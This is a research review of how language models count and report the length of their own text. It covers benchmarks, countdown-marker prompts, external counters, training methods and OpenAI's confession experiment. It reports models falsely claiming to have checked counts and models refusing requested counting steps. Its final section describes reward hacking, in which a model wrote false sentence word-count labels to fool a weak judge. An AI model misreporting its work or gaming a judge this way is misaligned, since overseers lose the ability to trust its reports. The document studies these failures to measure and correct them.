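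To separate these causes, we would need cases in which the model is known to have had the right count, and LIFEBench didn't create any. It gave the models no program, numbered list or chance to review the finished text. Nine of the 26 were reasoning models, which could draft and count in their traces, but the procedure didn't require it. Its results therefore can't be used to calculate how often false length claims persist when the model has the right count.

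The experiment also asked for the report in the same prompt as the target, which causes several problems:

- The target was available to copy, and no comparison group reported a length without having seen one.
- Each model wrote its text for that particular target. Targets and true lengths therefore tend to rise together, and a report that follows one will partly follow the other.
- The model knew before it began writing that it would have to give a count, which may have changed how it wrote.
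- The fixed format required a number, so a model without a count had no accepted way to say that it didn't know.

The last point also affects how we should judge the models' honesty. Giving a false number because the format requires one is less serious than volunteering "I counted the words".

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to giving the models a counting aid. Zhang and colleagues told them to insert a marker after every 100 words, with target lengths from 512 to 8,192 words. At short and moderate targets, most models kept the gaps between markers near 100 words. The gaps became less regular in longer texts, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ranged from 50 to 800 words. But o3-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet-Thinking kept their gaps close to 100 words at every target.

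Some models could therefore keep track of length over short stretches, even in a long text. The two experiments were separate, however, so the models had no markers to use when they reported their word counts. Combining the experiments would be an easy next step, since a model could estimate its total from the markers: 23 markers at 100-word intervals mean about 2,300 words. If it placed those markers correctly and then reported 4,096 words, the markers in its own text would contradict its claim.

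### Measurements since LIFEBench

Xiao and colleagues tested length estimation separately from writing by giving three small models their own finished summaries. The models estimated the length of short texts fairly well, but their errors grew as the texts got longer, whether they were estimating tokens, words or sentences.

Llama-3.1-8B estimated words much better than tokens, and it was also better at meeting word targets. Its summaries missed targets of 100 to 400 words by 33 words on average, and targets of 100 to 400 tokens by 109 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the 26 models in LIFEBench, so for at least one of those models there is separate evidence that it misjudges the length of a text even when it has the whole text to read.

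Several of the LIFEBench researchers then tried to fix the problem through training. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, attribute it to the lack of an internal representation of length. They trained four small models to state the correct word count of texts the models had written. The training also rewarded texts that came close to the target length. The models improved by an average of 20.92 points on three tests of following length instructions, 4.59 points more than with the best alternative based on reinforcement learning.

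That extra gain suggests that models miss their targets partly because they count poorly. But the points measure the length of the texts, not whether the models' claims about them are true. The diagnosis also seems too strong, because one of the four models was Llama-3.1-8B, in which Merzouk and colleagues found a signal of length. Perhaps the model represents length roughly but can't turn that into a word count without training.

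All of these later studies used small models. A brief search found no 2026 study that repeats the self-report experiment on current frontier models. The recent figures for frontier models show only whether they meet their length targets. For example, Zhan and colleagues tested thirteen models on short tasks. Under the plainest wording, the eleven models outside Google's Gemini family missed targets of 5 to 12 words by an average of 0.71 words. If these eleven had reported the target as their word count, without counting, they would have been right in about half of their answers and off by less than one word on average.

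As models meet their length targets more often, their unchecked claims are true more often, so an accurate self-report becomes weaker evidence that the model counted. A new version of the experiment would need to look separately at the texts that miss their targets, because copying the target and counting correctly give different numbers only in those texts.

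## Numbering words and reasoning at length: when they restore counting and when they do not

Numbering the words makes counting easier by breaking it into small steps. For the sentence "The library opens at nine", the model would write "1 The, 2 library, 3 opens, 4 at, 5 nine". For each entry, it copies the next word of the sentence and adds one to the previous number. The previous word and number are both in the text it has just written, so it never has to work out how many words came before. The last number in the list is the count.

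A reasoning trace can serve the same purpose if the model uses it to number the words.

### Countdown markers

In August 2025, Xie and Lee published a prompt that makes a model number its words while it writes them. For a target of five words, the output looks like this:

> <5>The <4>library <3>opens <2>at <1>nine. <0>

The numbers count down so that the model can track how many words remain and stop at zero. The prompt states the rules, gives a correct example and warns against three errors: stopping early, repeating a marker, and finishing with a row of markers with no words between them. The researchers removed the markers before measuring the length.

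They chose to number every word after asking eleven models to count the tokens in sentences of one to ten words. The models were right at least 95% of the time for one or two words, but less than 20% of the time, on average, for ten. With a marker only every five words, a model would still have to count the words between markers. The test may understate the models' ability to count words, because it asked for "tokens", which could reasonably include punctuation marks or pieces of words.

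In the main experiment, the models had to write a coherent English passage on any topic with exactly the requested number of words, between 1 and 1,000. The table compares the results of a plain request and the countdown prompt for six of the models.

| Model | Exact length, plain request | Exact length, markers | Average miss, plain request | Average miss, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 129 words | 2 words |
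| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 618 words | 8 words |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% | 168 words | 87 words |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 1,101 words | 50 words |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% | 34 words | 347 words |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6% | 38.9% | 486 words | 26 words |

The countdown markers greatly helped most models. With them, o4-mini hit the exact length more often, but its average error was much larger because it sometimes refused the task or stopped after a few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that the model mistook the countdown for a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

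The method worked less well in Chinese, where GPT-4.1 hit the exact length in 53.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in only 1%. It was also less effective for longer texts. On LIFEBench's exact targets, which go up to 8,192 words, it raised GPT-4.1's result from 4.5% to 39.1%.

The paper's best-known figure, more than 95% compliance for GPT-4.1, comes from a third test, MT-Bench-LI, which adds length targets to a varied set of instructions. The text gives 96.3% for this test, but two of the paper's tables and its discussion of writing quality give 74.9%, so the lower figure is safer. On this test, the markers also lowered the average quality score, which another model assigned, from 4.84 to 4.06. When GPT-4.1 first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with markers, the score rose to 5.33 and 66.9% of the answers had the exact length.

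These experiments measured the length of texts, not whether claims about them were true. The most useful detail for the length test is that 87% of the method's failures on LIFEBench were texts one word short, because the model had run a marker and its word together. A text can therefore contain a complete countdown from 250 and still have only 249 words.

### How counting capacity is measured

Dai and Fan made numbering harder by using strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a". They started with one item and added one at a time, asking the model for the count once at each length and allowing no tools, until its answers had become mostly wrong.

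Their measure, counting capacity, is the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. It isn't simply the point of the first mistake, since in 284 of the 296 measurements the model gave an exact answer again at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead try every possible cut between short and long strings. They require an accuracy above one half before the cut and below one half after it, and choose the cut that makes the observed answers most probable. The quantity they maximize is:

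> log-likelihood = c₁ ln p₁ + w₁ ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + w₂ ln(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and w₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers before the cut, and p₁ is the share that are correct. Terms with subscript 2 are the same quantities after the cut.

Suppose a model answers once at each length from 1 to 20. It is right up to 10, except at 7, and wrong from 11 onwards, except at 13. A cut after 10 leaves nine correct answers out of ten before it and one out of ten after it, which gives a log-likelihood of −6.5. A cut after 6, just before the first mistake, gives −8.4. No other cut gives a higher log-likelihood than the cut after 10, so the capacity is 10.

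The researchers also check whether there is a boundary at all. A single accuracy of one half for all twenty lengths would give a log-likelihood of −13.9. The cut has to improve on this by more than 3.0, the natural logarithm of twenty. It improves on it by 7.4.

Dai and Fan took 296 measurements of 205 models because they tested many of them both with and without reasoning. The median was 50 items, and the maximum was 627, reached by Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Later models often did worse. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 5 reached 179 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94. The median was 56 for models released in 2026 and 35 for those released in 2023, although only four models came from 2023.

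A capacity of 50 also applies only to the string used to measure it. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters with commas between them but only 19 with section signs (§). Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

### Why more reasoning seldom helped

Dai and Fan compared immediate answers with answers after a reasoning trace in 77 models for which they could confirm that reasoning had been switched off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

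The effect of reasoning varied by model. Half of the changes were between a loss of three items and a gain of seven, but several DeepSeek models gained far more. They could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning, and 70 to 85 with reasoning and a larger token limit.

The 8,192-token limit could have hidden gains, since sixteen of the 77 models used it up before their answers turned wrong. Dai and Fan repeated those measurements with a limit of 32,768 tokens, which raised the median change for all 77 models from zero to one item. Eight of the sixteen ran out again, on strings of only 40 to 100 items. Writing out a string of 100 items once takes about 400 tokens, so these models had ample room to number every item.

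Dai and Fan attribute the failure to a lack of landmarks tying a partial count to a place in the string. To test this, they gave three models other many-step tasks in which each step had its own line or name. In one, the model started from a number and applied a list of additions and subtractions in order. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, made no errors on lists of up to 320 changes, the longest tested, so it could keep updating a number for hundreds of steps when it could tell which step came next.

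### From identical items to ordinary prose

A model numbering the words of a summary can use the words themselves to keep its place. After writing "117 funding", it can find "funding" in the text and continue with the next word. Common words such as "the" recur, but the words around them usually differ. Numbering should therefore work for much longer in prose than in a string of identical letters.

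A median counting capacity of 50 items is no reason to expect a model to fail when it numbers the words of a 236-word summary. Results from GPT-4.1 give some support for this. Dai and Fan measured its capacity at 54 items, yet with countdown markers it wrote passages of up to 1,000 words to the exact length 94% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the first task involves reading a string and the second involves writing new text, and Dai and Fan did not ask models to number prose.

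Landmarks help only if the model uses them. In another experiment, Dai and Fan mixed the letter to be counted with other symbols and had six open-weight models, whose parameters are public, answer immediately. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts that the same models handled reliably in uniform strings. Varied text may therefore be harder than uniform text to count immediately, even though it is easier to number word by word. A poor immediate estimate in the length test is thus little evidence of whether the model could count the same summary with a list.

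### What models write when they say they are counting

To find out why reasoning helped so little, Dai and Fan collected 1,728 stored traces from their counting tests and read all 697 that led to a wrong answer or no answer, using a language model to help classify them. In 434 of these (62%), the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. The traces failed in four main ways.

| What happened in the trace | Traces |
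|---|---|
| The model named a number first and then "confirmed" it, or described a method without carrying it out | 104 |
| The model numbered its own copy of the string, which had more or fewer items than the original | 247 |
| The model did count but made a slip, such as getting the size of the last group wrong | 151 |
| The model kept recounting until it ran out of tokens, or its total never reached the answer | 195 |

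In one trace from the first group, the model had 37 items to count, well below its capacity of 119. It wrote, "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", and gave 36, but the trace contained no counting. A false claim to have run code is similar, but it can be checked against a log, whereas mental counting leaves no such record.

In the 57 traces where the model named a number before counting, every check that followed agreed with that number. This is especially relevant to length claims, because a request for 250 words gives the model a number before it starts to write. In this experiment the prompt contained no target, so the model had to produce the number itself.

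Correct answers did not always come from counting either. Among 80 correct answers beyond a model's capacity, 30 had traces that did not complete the enumeration. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. If it had told a user that it had counted every item, that claim would have been false even though the number was right.

Some companies provide only a summary of the reasoning, so a count that is missing from the visible trace may have been in the original. The visible reasoning in the 434 traces often can't support the answer, but this doesn't prove that the model didn't count. Experimenters should therefore have the model write its numbered list in the answer, where a program can check it, rather than rely on a statement in the trace that the model has checked the count.

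### Counting a draft before answering

In a case study, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet targets of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words and saw it count and revise drafts in its reasoning. This helped only partly with short texts and failed with longer ones.

The token limit may be part of the reason. An 8,192-word draft takes roughly 11,000 tokens. If numbering 236 words takes about a thousand tokens, numbering the whole draft takes another 35,000, and the final answer adds 11,000 more. The total is about 57,000 of the 65,536 tokens the researchers allowed, which leaves no room to number a second draft. A model could save tokens by counting in larger groups, but then it would have to estimate the size of each group.

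LIFEBench's overall scores also show only modest gains from reasoning. For exact targets, turning on reasoning raised the length scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B by about six points each. Qwen3-32B's score hardly changed, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points lower than the standard one.

A correct count in the trace, like a tool result, applies only to the draft that the model counted. If the model changes a sentence afterwards, it may report a length that was correct for the draft but is false for the answer. The experimenter should therefore compare the two before treating the claim as a misreport.

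### When a model is told to count one by one and doesn't

A model can also answer without counting step by step. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, gave GPT-5.2 strings of up to 101 zeros and ones and asked whether there were more ones than zeros. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the strings got longer. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to string length.

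This growth matches a mathematical result in the same paper. Tomlinson and colleagues analysed a simplified language model that can use only a limited amount of information from earlier text when it writes each token. They proved that, for this task, the length of the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string, so a method with a fixed number of steps will fail once the string is long enough. If the simplified model is a good approximation of real ones, a brief trace is unlikely to count arbitrary strings reliably, however confidently the model states the total.

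The researchers then kept internal reasoning off and told GPT-5.2 to count the ones step by step in its answer. It often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. The same kind of instruction worked well on two other tasks, finding matching numbers and searching a network, and the model could solve the counting task with reasoning on. It could therefore write out a procedure and count, but it did not reliably do both together when told to.

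Tomlinson and colleagues think GPT-5.2 probably counted the ones in its internal reasoning, because its token use grew steadily, but they could not read that reasoning. Dai and Fan measured a capacity of 152 identical items for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Tomlinson and colleagues' result is compatible with that limit, because their longest string of zeros and ones was shorter.

If the model refuses to number the words in the length test, the enumeration has failed, so repeating "250 words" is no evidence about whether its false claim would persist once it had counted. The refusal also doesn't show that the model is unable to number the words. The experimenter can ask again with reasoning turned on, or give the model a program that counts words.

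### Copying can fail too

Numbering a text requires copying it, and copying has its own limit. Dai and Fan tested copying separately with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had to copy a string of identical items into a tool call, a message that a model sends to an outside program, but did not have to count the items. A program then compared the number of items in the copy with the number in the original.

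| Model | Counting capacity | Exact copying up to | Typical error in longer copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 items | 420 items | 50 to 200 items missing |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 items | 448 items | Up to 475 items too many |

Copying worked for longer than counting. This fits the idea that landmarks matter, because a model that is copying can compare what it has written with the original as it goes. Copying still failed after a few hundred items, and nothing in the tool call showed the error.

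Copying errors can affect code execution as well as numbered lists. If a program receives an altered copy of the summary, it will count the copy correctly but return the wrong length for the original. A model that reports that number has used the tool as intended and still made a false claim, which is a further reason to supply the summary as a file. A 236-word summary should be easier to copy than hundreds of identical letters, but omitting one sentence would change the count.

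### Checking the numbered list

Before an experimenter treats the ability to count as restored, a program has to compare the model's list with the saved text. Besides skipping numbers, a model that is asked to number the 236-word summary could go wrong in these ways:

| What the model writes | Last number | Why it is not a working count |
|---|---|---|
| A list in which two words share the number 88 | 235 | One word has no number of its own |
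| A list that stops at word 200 | 200 | The model stopped at a round number before the end |
| A complete list followed by 14 words that aren't in the summary | 250 | The model continued past the end of the text |
| "I numbered every word and got 236", without a list | 236 | The number is right, but there is no enumeration to check |

The persistence rate for enumeration excludes all four cases. The third is the easiest to misread, because the last number equals the target even though the text the model counted was 14 words too long. Someone who looked only at the ending might conclude that the model had counted correctly and that its original claim was true, while someone who knew the true count but didn't check the list might conclude that the model had the right number and ignored it.

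A model may number its words correctly and still not use the list in its answer. Some of the wrong answers that Dai and Fan examined contradicted the reasoning that came with them, even though the prompt set no target length for the model to claim it had met. A model could likewise contradict a correct list of 236 words, so the control runs with no target length should also include numbered lists.

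## Recounting a finished text and using an external counter

A program can do the counting instead of a numbered list. In January 2026, Xiao and colleagues had three small models estimate the length of their finished texts unaided, then write new texts while a program kept count.

### The same models without and with a counter

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B made larger errors on longer summaries. The prompt contained only the summary and the question, so the models had no target to copy. It also required a number in a fixed format, so a model without a count had to guess.

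This is close to the recount condition with the target hidden. Because the models' estimates were wrong, miscounting is a plausible cause of any false length claims they make.

A recount with the target in view could also fail because the model compares its claim with the target instead of counting. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four models with up to 3.8 billion parameters check solutions to simple sums, such as one that adds 5 and 8, gets 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples. The models relied heavily on parts of the network that compare the numbers in the solution with each other. This comparison took place in the middle layers, before the later layers had fully worked out the sum. A model that checked its word count this way would find that the 250 in its claim matches the 250 in the request, and might accept the claim. The study did not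 test word counts, so this is only a possible mechanism.

In Xiao and colleagues' second experiment, a program paused the model at the end of each sentence, counted the text so far and inserted the number before the model continued. The prompt explained what the inserted numbers meant. The program supplied them automatically, so the setup is more like requiring the model to run a counting program than giving it the option.

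The table gives the results for summaries of US government reports. A text is "on target" if it is within 10 words or 10 tokens of the requested length, or has exactly the requested number of sentences.

| Model and unit | Average miss, no counter | Average miss, counter | On target, no counter | On target, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, words | 60.61 | 21.23 | 6.06% | 47.50% |
| Qwen3-8B, tokens | 52.04 | 22.81 | 15.20% | 58.24% |
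| Qwen3-8B, sentences | 3.83 | 0.57 | 35.59% | 79.47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, words | 32.83 | 16.22 | 14.32% | 43.17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | 108.65 | 33.88 | 5.93% | 41.30% |
| Qwen3-4B, words | 70.74 | 31.96 | 8.31% | 38.53% |
| Qwen3-4B, tokens | 58.19 | 61.30 | 11.94% | 21.35% |

The counter cut Qwen3-8B's average miss for word targets by about two thirds. The reduction was larger for the same model's biographies, where the average miss fell from 55 words to 9.

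Even so, more than half of Qwen3-8B's summaries were over 10 words off. The spacing of the counts may explain many of these misses. Suppose every sentence has 25 words and the target is equally likely to fall anywhere within a sentence. A model that always stops at the last sentence end before the target would be within 10 words 44% of the time, and one that always chooses the nearer sentence end would do so 84% of the time. Spacing can't be the whole explanation, because the average miss was 21 words, while it would be about 12 for the first model and 6 for the second.

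The sentence targets are more telling because the program gave Qwen3-8B an up-to-date count at every point where it could reasonably stop, yet a fifth of the summaries had the wrong number of sentences. Unless the program misjudged where some sentences ended, the model had the right number and didn't act on it. Stopping at the right moment is a different task from reporting a number, but the result suggests that a model can fail to use a count in its context.

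For token targets, the share of Qwen3-4B's summaries that were on target nearly doubled, but the average miss rose slightly, so some of the other summaries must have missed by much more than before. The same thing happened with its biographies. When Xiao and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the average miss for the summaries fell to 26 tokens. The example without the counter made no improvement, so the smaller model seems to have needed both the count and a demonstration of how to use it. For Qwen3-8B's word targets, however, adding the example raised the average miss with the counter from 21 words to 51.

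The two experiments together suggest that these models miss their targets partly because they lack a count. But the number inserted after every sentence is also a reminder of the length requirement, and none of the comparisons included a reminder without a count. A stricter test would sometimes insert wrong numbers. If the program overstated the length by 20%, a model that relied on it would stop at about 208 words when aiming for 250.

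Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on texts with the counts inserted. For token targets on general questions, ordinary fine-tuning on length reduced Qwen3-8B's average miss from 60 to 24, and fine-tuning with the counts reduced it to 16. They report that training also led the models to call the counter themselves, which would be useful in the optional-code condition.

They did not ask any model to state the length of a text it had written with the counter. With a small addition, the program could insert the final count after the last sentence, and the experimenter could then ask the model how long the text was. If the model had just read 236 and answered 250, its answer would count clearly toward the persistence rate.

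### Training models to count their own texts

LARFT, the training method that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, tries to teach the model to count instead of giving it a counter. It combines two objectives. The first rewards a text for being close to its target:

> reward = max(0, 1 − |length − target| ÷ target)

A 236-word text with a target of 250 scores 1 − 14/250 = 0.944. The model writes four texts for each prompt, and training makes those that score above the average of the four more likely.

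The second objective uses the same texts as counting exercises. The model receives one of its own texts, without the target, and must give the number of words. A program supplies the correct answer. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

> counting loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct count)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the answer 236 a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gives that answer a probability of one in a hundred. The researchers multiply this loss by a weight that starts at 0.01 and falls to zero, then add it to the loss from the first objective, so counting matters most early in training. Removing this schedule lowered one model's score on LIFEBench from 80.57 to 73.44.

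On LIFEBench targets below 4,000 words, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.84 before training, 70.94 with the length reward alone and 80.57 with both objectives. The 26.73-point gain with both objectives is larger than the average improvement of about 21 points across all the models and length tests.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models only to count. This barely changed how well the models wrote to length. Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. When they added the length reward after this training, the models scored 3.93 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone. Counting practice therefore seems to help a model learn to meet length targets, but isn't enough by itself.

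This interpretation assumes that the practice made the models better at counting. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the trained models gave the right count, but they did train a linear probe to predict the length of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from the network's activity at the first and last tokens. On 100 prompts with targets from 128 to 512 words, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the true length after LARFT than before.

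The probe's result is weak evidence that LARFT improves counting. The prompt contained the target length, so the network's activity probably carried information about it. Because LARFT makes texts closer to their target lengths, a probe that detected only the target would predict the true length better after training.

The missing measurement would be easy, because the researchers already had a counting prompt and the correct answers. They could report the share of exact counts before and after training, for texts the models had not trained on. They could then put the target back in the prompt, because a model trained to count accurately without a target might still report 250 when the prompt includes that target.

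### Retrying until the answer fits

A program can also reject texts that break the limit. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, built a system that used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to answer patients' questions from their hospital notes in at most 75 words. A program checked each answer's length, format and references to the notes. If an answer failed, the system sent it back to the model with a message naming the error, up to five times.

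The table gives the results for 470 test answers. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Attempt | Answers that had passed | Share of remaining failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 2 | 72.8% | 24% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 49% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 36% |
| 5 | 98.1% | 79% |
| Final | 100% | 100% |

These rates cover all the requirements, but 94.9% of the first-attempt errors on the test set concerned the word count. The 470 answers came from ten experiments on the same 47 cases, so they are not independent trials.

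The first correction fixed only about a quarter of the failures. Arvan and colleagues don't specify whether the correction message included the answer's measured length. If it stated only that the answer exceeded 75 words, the model had to make each retry without a count of how many words to cut. Comparing that message with one that read "Your answer has 83 words; the limit is 75" would show how much including the measured length helps.

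In a blog post about the system, *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, Arvan argues that 64.3% is the real measure of the model and that the final 100% should be credited to the software around it. That is fair, but his claim that the model "couldn't count to 75" goes further than the data. The prompt asked for 70 to 75 words, which left little room for error, and the experiment recorded whether an answer broke the limit, not whether the model had tried to count the words or how long it thought the answer was.

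Yuan did ask for a report after a correction. An outside checker identified the requests that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed and supplied the correct values. The model then had to change only those parts and list each item it had fixed. Of the 25 items it reported as fixed, 18 still failed. In 13 of its 27 answers, it gave the report but left out the corrected text.

The items covered other requests as well as length, and several items could come from the same answer. Even so, the result shows why a correct measurement of one version may not prevent a false claim about the next. The checker had measured the original text, but the model had no measurement of its revision, so "Fixed" was at best an unchecked claim.

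### Meeting the target and telling the truth about it

Xiao and colleagues' counter, LARFT's reward and Arvan and colleagues' retries are all designed to help a model meet the target length, not report its length truthfully. They can therefore make false length claims rarer without making the model more truthful. If Qwen3-8B had ended every summary by stating that it was within 10 words of the requested length, about 6% of these statements would have been true without the counter and 47.5% with it, although the model would have written the same sentence every time.

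The retries would have an even larger effect. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had described every test answer as meeting all the requirements, more than a third of the descriptions would have been false at the first attempt and none after the retries, even though only the outside program would have done any checking.

This is a good solution for someone who just needs a 75-word answer, but it doesn't help explain the original false claims, because it removes the texts that would reveal them. None of these studies asked a model about texts that had missed their targets with a correct count in view, so none provides a persistence rate.

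LARFT's counting exercise comes closest to training truthful reports, since the only way to reduce the loss is to favour the correct number. That number is the text's actual length, even if the text missed its target badly. But the model gives this answer in a separate prompt, where it has no length request to meet and no earlier claim to stay consistent with.

### How counting with code can go wrong

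A model can run code in good faith and still end up with a false length claim.

The model may count a draft and then edit it. Suppose the program correctly counts 250 words in a draft, and the model then changes "in order to" to "to" in seven places. Each change removes two words, which leaves 236, but the model still reports 250. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the program's input with the text the user received, character by character. A system can prevent the problem by having the program deliver the file it has just counted, so that the model cannot revise it after the count.

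The model may also miscopy the text when it types it into the program, as models did with long strings in Dai and Fan's copying test. The same comparison will show the difference. If the answer was already complete when the model typed the copy, any difference is a copying error. If the model wrote its answer after running the program, the difference could equally be a late edit.

Another possibility is that the model's program follows a different counting rule from the checker. The published checker from Zhan and colleagues splits the text at any run of blank space, including line breaks. A program that splits only at the space character would count the last word of each paragraph and the first word of the next as one word, so it would return 232 for a 236-word summary in five paragraphs separated by blank lines.

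Numbers and punctuation cause similar differences. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues used to count words for LARFT splits "1,200" at the comma and counts two words, while splitting at spaces gives one. The standard Linux word-counting command, which splits at spaces, counts a comma as a word if it has a space on each side, so a Baeldung tutorial removes the space before the comma before counting.

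Yuan's system had such a mismatch between two programs. One counted Chinese characters as the model wrote and controlled when the model could stop, and the other checked the finished text. After a correction, the checker no longer counted punctuation marks, but the first program still did, so it could let the model stop too early. Yuan then gave both programs the same rule and generated the answers again. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the number of answers that met every request the system had recognized rose from 263 to 284 out of 329.

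The experimenter runs both the model's code and the reference code on the saved text to check whether their counts match. If the model's code returns 250, the reference code returns 236 and the model reports 250, the claim is false under the stated rule, but the model has reported its tool result accurately. It may have misunderstood the rule or written faulty code.

Finally, the model may never call the tool, so the experimenter should check the system's log for a call. If there was one, the experimenter should also check that the model received the output before making the claim. If a model opens with "Here is your 250-word summary", then runs the program, gets a count of 236 and leaves the opening unchanged, the experimenter should record the original claim separately from the failure to correct it.

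### Has a model counted with code and then stated another number?

Two searches of the preprint literature and one of the wider web found no case from 2026 in which a model counted its final text correctly with code and then gave the user a different number. The searches did not cover system cards (developers' reports on testing a new model) or collections of logged transcripts. Either could contain an example, so these results are weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

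These experiments could not have shown a model misstating a correct word count it already had. Yuan's false length claims came from models that ran no code. Xiao and colleagues inserted correct counts but collected no claims, and Arvan and colleagues kept the checking program outside the model. Models have reportedly misstated other measurements, but a word count has the advantage that anyone with the text and the counting rule can repeat it.

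A convincing case would need the exact text passed to the program, the code, its output and the complete final answer, all from the system's own records. One example would not be enough, because a model might misread one tool result in several hundred, and someone who searched enough transcripts would eventually find such an error. The researcher should therefore report how many correct code counts they examined and how many false claims followed them.

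That total would make a negative result informative too. If 300 independent runs produced no false claim after a correct count, the true rate of such claims would probably be below about 1%, using the standard 95% bound of three divided by the number of runs. With 30 runs, the bound would be 10%, so the model could still be misreporting its count fairly often.

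## OpenAI's confession experiment: false word counts written beside sentences

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), by Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues, describes an OpenAI experiment in which training led a model to write false word counts beside its sentences. When a separate prompt asked whether it had met the length requirements, the model admitted that it hadn't. Unlike the studies with a counting program, this experiment never gave the model the right number. The question and the reward for answering it changed between the false count and the admission.

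### A separate report, rewarded for honesty

Like LARFT, the experiment used reinforcement learning, but a judge, not a formula, scored the answers. The judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If it gives high scores to answers that only look right, training will produce more of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a confession is a second output that the model writes after its answer. A message from the developer tells the model to list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A judge then scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation.

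*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where offenders can report themselves, collect the reward and keep what they gained from the offence. For the paper, OpenAI used relatively little data and computation to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its leading models at the time.

### Labels that misled the judge

In the sentence-count experiment, each task set a word count for every sentence of the answer. The researchers deliberately used a weaker OpenAI model, which was not very good at counting, to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained began to write the required number, such as "(12)", after a sentence even when the sentence had a different length.

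Two measures show what happened next. Both cover only answers with wrong word counts:

> judge accuracy = share of these answers that the judge marks as wrong
>
> confession accuracy = share of these answers that the model admits are wrong

Judge accuracy started at around 50% and fell during training, according to Wu, one of the paper's authors. Confession accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The answers also got worse, as measured by a stronger evaluator, while the weak judge's scores for them rose.

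In OpenAI's published example, the user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The table compares the word-count labels on the first three sentences with their true counts, found by splitting the text at spaces and leaving out the labels.

| Sentence | Label | True count |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly." | 12 | 11 |
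| The chef swaps a tasting spoon for a tennis racquet | 18 | 19 |
| The chef describes tennis | 12 | 20 |

OpenAI marks the example as translated, so the sentences may have had different lengths in the original. But the model also wrote in its confession that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words. A checker that counted the label as a word would find 12 in the first sentence, but 20 and 21 in the other two.

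Before the letter, the model wrote in its reasoning, "We should approximate but may not be exact." In its confession, the model wrote that it had tried and failed to meet the length requirement, and that it had even labelled each sentence with a number.

### Why the answers and confessions moved apart

Barak and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each reward is to earn. If an honest attempt at a difficult programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, training will favour the trick. A false confession may also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one earns more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

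The same reasoning applies to the chef's letter. Writing every sentence to an exact length is hard, and a judge that catches only half of the failures will often miss a false label. To confess, the model only needs to point to one sentence of the wrong length, and the judge only needs to check that sentence. Even a poor counter can usually confirm that a sentence has 20 words instead of 12.

Confessing honestly was therefore the easiest way for the model to get a high score. It could have produced this result without becoming more honest in general, and its answers clearly did not become more honest.

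### What the admission shows about the label

If a model writes "(12)" after a sentence and later writes in its confession that the sentence has a different length, it has access to evidence against the label. Inability to count is therefore a poor explanation for the label.

High confession accuracy alone would not establish this access. A model that always confessed would score 100% on OpenAI's measure without counting any words, because the measure covers only answers that were wrong. Always confessing could also earn a good reward. If a model hit each sentence's target 80% of the time, independently, only 11% of ten-sentence letters would meet all their targets (0.8¹⁰), so "did not comply" would be correct for the other 89%.

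Barak and colleagues report that when an answer did comply, the confessions were also highly accurate, more so than the judge. That counts against this explanation, because it means the model could tell good answers from bad ones at least some of the time.

False confessions were more common elsewhere in the paper. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the combined results of five tests for hallucination (stating made-up things as fact). In 42.2% of cases the model neither hallucinated nor confessed, and in 11% it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't occurred. It confessed falsely in about a fifth of the cases without a hallucination (11 ÷ 53.2), so an admission about a word count also needs checking against the text.

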